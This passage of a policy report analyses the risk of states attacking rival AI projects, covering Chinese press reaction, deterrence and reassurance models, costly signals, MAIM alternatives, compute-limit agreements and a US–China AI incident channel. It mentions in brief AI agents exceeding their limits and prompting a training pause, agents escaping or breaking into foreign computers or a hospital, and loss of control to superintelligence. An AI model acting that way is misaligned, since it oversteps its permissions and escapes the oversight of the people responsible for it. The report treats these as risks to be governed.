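The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It also noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later became the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, and argued that extreme ideas could become official policy as people move between think tanks and government.

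The Global Times read too much into one of Stokes's remarks. He had said that policymakers should study the technology and "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as earlier officials did with nuclear weapons. The newspaper took this as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Think tanks do want to influence policy, but he was talking about understanding a technology before deciding what to do about it.

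Guancha, a Chinese news site, likewise accused the paper of using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, and of pushing competition towards open war.

Both pieces are commentary. The Global Times often takes a harsher tone than Chinese diplomats, and its editorials do not bind the government. Neither piece says what China would do after an attack on a data centre, so an American planner could not infer a Chinese red line from them. They are better evidence of how an American proposal reaches Chinese readers. Within about a week of publication, those readers were being told that a think tank close to the American government had discussed bombing their country, and few of them will have read the recommendation for diplomatic channels.

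The Global Times also made an argument that does not depend on its view of American motives. If any country can label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, no country's are safe. The United States has the most computing power, so it has the most to lose from such a rule.

### China might follow instead of attacking

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller cautions that Beijing may prefer to be a fast follower rather than attack. A country that is behind can let the leader spend the money and take the risks, then copy what works.

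Suppose such a country would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it. It can try to catch up, or it can attack first and try to catch up only if the attack fails. An attack would itself cause a loss of 30 and have a 60 per cent chance of removing the danger. If the country has an 80 per cent chance of catching up, its expected loss is 20 without an attack and 38 with one. Attacking is better only if the chance of catching up is below 50 per cent.

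China's current priorities fit a strategy of following the leader in AI. Stokes writes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley. In January 2026, panellists at a meeting of legislators and experts cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They noted that American companies often emphasise frontier breakthroughs, whereas China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. A government with that strategy can do well with models that are some months old.

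The evidence concerns China's priorities while catching up still looks possible. It is a much weaker guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they came to believe that an American lead was about to become permanent. Stokes recommends ensuring that American resources and technology do not aid Chinese AI. This could slow China down, but in the example above it could also push China's chance of catching up below the level at which attack becomes attractive.

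The United States could also follow fast by stealing or reverse engineering Chinese AGI, which Stokes recommends it prepare to do. This would be far less dangerous than bombing.

### Countries caught between the two

Participants in this debate have so far discussed other states mainly as locations for someone else's chips or data centres. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the Gulf states could suffer from an attack meant to stop an American project. They could also influence the race without attacking anyone, by refusing to host data centres or supply equipment.

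European AI companies trail the frontier by perhaps 6 to 12 months, and European governments depend on the United States for much of their security. A European attack on an American project therefore seems very unlikely. These governments are more likely to have to respond to a crisis they did not cause and do not understand.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. Because the exercises were about criminal misuse, they provide little evidence about whether a European government would support, resist or join an attack on a rival's project. There is even less evidence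 about Russia and India, which have nuclear weapons but no leading AI developer. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might choose war if it lost hope of keeping up, but they infer this from Russia's incentives.

### What a rival would make of calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

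President Trump took the opposite view. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI. At the end of the month, however, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", so his appeal for restraint contains a warning that American AI may soon advance much faster. A Chinese official might believe the warning but doubt the restraint, because Amodei cannot commit his competitors, let alone his government. If a slowdown needed five developers to hold back, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five would hold back would be 33 per cent.

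The official might also suspect that American companies wanted everyone to slow down while they were ahead. Companies are more convincing when they give something up. OpenAI lost income and time when it paused training of its most capable models in September, after its agents had exceeded their limits. But outsiders could not check how complete the pause was, and OpenAI intended to resume once it had better safeguards.

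Foreign governments may take Trump's statements more seriously because he commands the armed forces and could support or restrain the companies. He may be addressing American voters and investors, but a rival cannot be sure of that. In the adapted version of Tan's model, a state will deploy a possibly unsafe system for a smaller prize if it thinks its rival is more likely to deploy. A president who persuades Beijing that the United States will not stop therefore gives China a reason to take greater risks with its own systems, even if he never threatens China.

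## Ways to make attack less attractive

A government deciding whether to attack an AI project compares what it expects to happen if it attacks with what it expects if it holds back. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the measures that could change this comparison under three approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

Let *s* be the chance that an attack stops the project, *L* the loss the attacker expects if the project goes ahead, and *C* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack is worthwhile when *s* × *L* exceeds *C*. Protection lowers *s*, threats raise *C*, and reassurance lowers *L*.

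| What the defender does | *s* | *L* | *s* × *L* | *C* | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40 | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| Protects its project | 45% | 40 | 18 | 20 | No |
| Threatens retaliation | 60% | 40 | 24 | 30 | No |
| Reassures its rival | 60% | 30 | 18 | 20 | No |
| Protects its project but alarms its rival | 45% | 60 | 27 | 20 | Yes |

### Protect and preempt

Mueller lists active defences, concealment, harder targets and spare capacity, some of which could be in allied countries. These measures do not depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise. However, the defender pays for most of them in advance, and they may slow its own AI work. An attacker can also choose the weakest point, so a developer gains little by protecting its data centres if their power supply remains exposed.

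Protecting a project deters attacks only if the attacker would lose something by attacking. If the attacker loses 1 by launching a cyberattack and expects to lose 40 from the rival's success, even a 5 per cent chance of stopping the project is worth 2, so the attacker will try. Protection is therefore better at deterring missile strikes than hacking, because the attacker loses more by launching a missile strike.

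The last row of the table shows how protection can backfire. For example, a rival might see burying a data centre as part of a bid for dominance. Mueller thinks most protective measures threaten others less than weapons do. That is true of the measures themselves, but it is less reassuring to a rival that fears the AI they protect.

This approach also includes attacking the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, or even before it has developed them. Many such attacks would be preventive, despite the label "preempt", and they could start the war they were meant to avoid.

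### Threaten and respond

Threats can be cheaper than protection because the United States already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. But a threat to hit the attacker's AI projects in return may not be enough. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might accept such an exchange, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. The victim would then have to retaliate against something other than AI, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would escalate that far.

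Threats of retaliation are weak deterrents against attacks that the attacker can deny. Suppose an attack costs 5 to carry out and retaliation would cost the attacker another 100. A missile strike that everyone can trace would cost 105. Sabotage with a 10 per cent chance of exposure would cost 15 on average, so if *L* is 40, it is worthwhile when its chance of working is above 37.5 per cent. If investigators could identify the saboteur 40 per cent of the time, the average cost would rise to 45, and sabotage would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work. This is why Mueller values better ways of tracing attacks. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

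A government can make its threats more believable with public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. It could also put likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites instead, but a government relying on retaliation may want any attack to look like the start of a war. If deterrence failed, the people living nearby would be harmed.

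Forces that can retaliate can also attack first, so a rival may respond by building up its own forces. Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to make itself safer leave the other less safe.

### Reassure and reward

Even a strong threat may fail against a government that expects disaster if it does nothing. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He suggests that American and Chinese companies could exchange technology or develop some AI together. A multinational project that excluded China might still reassure it if Beijing expected America's allies to have a moderating influence.

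Rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Yearly access to computing services, for example, would give a rival more reason to keep its side of a bargain than a single transfer of chips. But sharing technology can also make the rival better able to attack. A government's words may achieve little if its actions contradict them, and a bad reputation changes slowly.

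MAIM's proposal to leave AI projects exposed is a form of reassurance, and it conflicts with protecting them. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough, because the industry is large, has spare capacity and is mostly privately owned.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is the hardest form of the commitment problem. They consider four kinds of costly signal, following the political scientist Kai Quek's classification.

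| Signal | When does the state pay? | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

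Sunk costs can help a state show that it is willing to fight, but they are poor evidence of restraint. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 40 in a preventive attack. A rival will attack unless it sees the state spend 30. The restrained state spends the 30 to avoid losing 40. The aggressive state also spends it, because it can dominate later and end up 70 ahead. The aggressive state would refuse only if it had to spend more than 140, but the restrained state would rather be attacked than spend more than 40. The rival therefore can't infer a state's intentions from its spending. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

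Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the state is penalized, or loses its deposit, only if it breaks its promise. A penalty above 100 would leave even the aggressive state with no reason to dominate. The rival would still not know which kind of state it faced, but that uncertainty would matter less.

A penalty that large may be hard to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. A deposit avoids both problems, though it may also have to be enormous.

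Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that affect every signal. The power shift problem is that a state will weigh gains and losses differently once it is much stronger. A deposit equal to 5 per cent of national income would be only 0.5 per cent of it if AI made the economy ten times larger. The type shift problem is that intentions change as leaders are replaced or power alters their aims. If a restrained government has a 3 per cent chance each year of becoming aggressive, the chance that it has changed is 8.7 per cent after three years and 11.5 per cent after four. In the earlier model, a rival that sees domination as ten times as bad as conflict will tolerate up to a 10 per cent chance of aggression, so it could rely on the government's promise for three years but not four.

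A rival needs less reassurance if it has any doubt that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or abuse it. A rival that expects to catch up within three years also does not need a promise that lasts forever.

But reassurance can remove some of this useful doubt. Suppose a rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and a 40 per cent chance that it would then abuse that advantage. The combined chance is 8 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold. Washington then announces strict rules for AI-designed weapons. The rival lowers its estimate of abuse to 30 per cent, but it also infers that such weapons are coming and raises its estimate of a decisive advantage to 40 per cent. The combined chance is now 12 per cent, so attack looks worthwhile. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but think the benefits probably outweigh it, because such rules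 would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

### From ordinary policy to self-disabling weapons

Some of the steps that Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and tell developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Private diplomatic assurances are weak evidence of intent because they are easy to give, but regular meetings could show whether American aims were changing. Several of these steps together might be enough, though one alone probably would not be.

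Congress could also demand a greater say in any first strike, but the wording of the law would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might take an hour and involve no soldiers, so it would fall outside that definition. Existing law also lets a president limit notice of some covert operations to a few congressional leaders.

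More ambitiously, a state could give what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes it impossible for that state to threaten other countries' survival later. It could build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or that refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet train systems to refuse reliably, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo that training. An AI that kept to its limits might still help invent a weapon that did not need AI, or build a successor without those limits. Locking the limits into every later system would create another danger, because people might be unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

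Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so the United States could not simply wait for their return before attacking. It might take them by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.
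- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the arsenal and neither side could trick them. A weapon that stops working inside a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it needs to know only where it is.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would automatically disable the attacker's own assets, such as its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar feature: after a complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could disable an innocent country's defences, and an enemy might try to cause one.

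Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. A government that feared preventive war enough to consider them might also have too little time to put them in place.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would improve its intelligence on rivals' progress and on AI accidents, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and wider society harder to cripple, through measures such as dispersal, better cybersecurity and practice operating with damaged systems.

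Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, a government never reaches a single moment when it must attack or lose everything. Similarly, in the earlier example, the same total loss of power led to war when it came at once but not when it came in ten steps. If automated research produced a sudden leap, a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep. Mazarr accepts that promises are not enough on their own, because the two countries trust each other too little.

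Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolved. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it. The United States therefore would not need to detect when China nears a dangerous threshold, although it would still need to know which weapons to counter.

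| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy towards a rival's project | Threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance | Promise not to attack it | Prepare to counter the weapons it makes possible |
| Policy towards one's own project | Leave it open to sabotage | Protect and disperse it | Make it more resilient |
| What could defeat the strategy | Sabotage that fails or starts a war | A sudden leap in AI | A weapon that nobody can counter in time |

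Both alternatives would make sabotage less likely to work, which would weaken the threat MAIM depends on. Mazarr's alternative conflicts with MAIM more sharply, because a government cannot promise not to attack its rival's project while threatening to sabotage it. Rideout conflicts with MAIM's aim of stopping a bid for superintelligence, because it prepares for the possibility that a rival succeeds.

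Neither alternative would prevent a reckless rival from building an AI it could not control. Resilience might limit the damage from smaller accidents, but probably not from an escaped superintelligence. Someone who mainly fears loss of control therefore has reason to want something stronger, either MAIM or limits that apply to everyone.

### What verified limits would need

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) outlines one system of limits on computation. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would set up an agency similar to the IAEA. Organisations that run large computing facilities would report how much computation they used. Later, the hardware would report directly to the agency, which would no longer have to rely on the organisations' own reports. The agency and its members would agree on legally binding limits, which the agency could lower as better methods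 made each chip more useful. Members would restrict exports of the best hardware to countries outside the agreement.

Reports from known chips cannot rule out unknown chips. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to confirm both that known AI systems follow the rules and that no secret ones exist. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of compute across a country. The technology for enforcing limits through the chips themselves might also take several years to develop.

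In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe express doubts about inspecting general-purpose AI. They propose a narrower arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to mark military AI with features such as watermarks or distinct hardware. These marks could help rivals tell military systems from civilian ones. Companies might join to avoid being shut out of profitable markets, but a company could still try to build superintelligence for civilian purposes.

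The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or could undermine verification, but still allow safe and beneficial AI for narrow purposes. Governments would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and then adopt the full agreement, which would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

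The agreement's monitoring is meant to catch secret violations and cannot stop a government that breaks the rules openly. Against open violations, the coalition would rely first on export controls, aimed mainly at countries outside the agreement. If those failed, or if a "rogue actor" was working towards superintelligence, members could use their "agreed-upon enforcement mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to cover force as well as sanctions.

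### Would enforcement end preventive attack?

A military strike to enforce such an agreement would still be preventive. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. A strike on a member could have a better legal basis if that member had consented to such strikes in the agreement. But a government accused of a violation could deny it, withdraw from the agreement or argue that its consent no longer applied.

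Countries outside the agreement would not have consented to its terms. The United Nations Security Council could authorise force against them, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto this. Without authorisation, a strike on an outsider would be hard to distinguish legally from any other preventive attack, however many countries took part.

Enforcement could still make attacks rarer. Under MAIM, a government that stops short of the red line has to trust that the rival threatening it will stop too. A verified agreement sets the same limits for every member, so a member that obeys them has less reason to fear falling behind. Shared inspections could also reduce false alarms. An agreement would therefore mainly lower *L*, the loss a government expects if it does not attack.

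If the agreement broke down, its legal authority would not protect the enforcers from retaliation. A coalition could strike a weak country far more safely than it could strike the United States or China, but those two are the most likely to be able to build superintelligence. If either openly defied the agreement, the others would again have to choose between a dangerous attack and accepting the risk of superintelligence. If the agreement had already slowed research, they might at least have more time to decide.

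### The US–China channel

The United States and China have so far agreed to something much more modest, which each government described separately after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called the same arrangements the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American wording is not evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

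The White House gave no date for opening the US-China communication channel for AI incidents and did not say which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the two governments emphasized different issues. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, linked the dialogue to Beijing's call for a central United Nations role in governing AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

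Both governments had scheduled the next talks for November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he described the incident channel as still being set up.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most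 that US-China relations allowed.

A channel of this kind could prevent an attack based on a misunderstanding, though it does nothing to stop a shift in power. In the earlier example, an intrusion by a rival's AI agents during a crisis had an 83 per cent chance of being deliberate. Suppose the rival would give early warning of half its accidents but only one in 20 of its deliberate attacks, because a warning gives up surprise. An intrusion that came with a warning would then have a 33 per cent chance of being deliberate. An explanation offered after the victim had found the intrusion would be much weaker evidence of an accident, since an attacker could offer the same one.

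The channel could also make an intrusion that came without a warning look more suspicious. With the same figures, such an intrusion would have about a 90 per cent chance of being deliberate, higher than without the channel. A company could therefore make an accident look more like an attack if it took two days to notice that its agents had escaped, or to tell its government.
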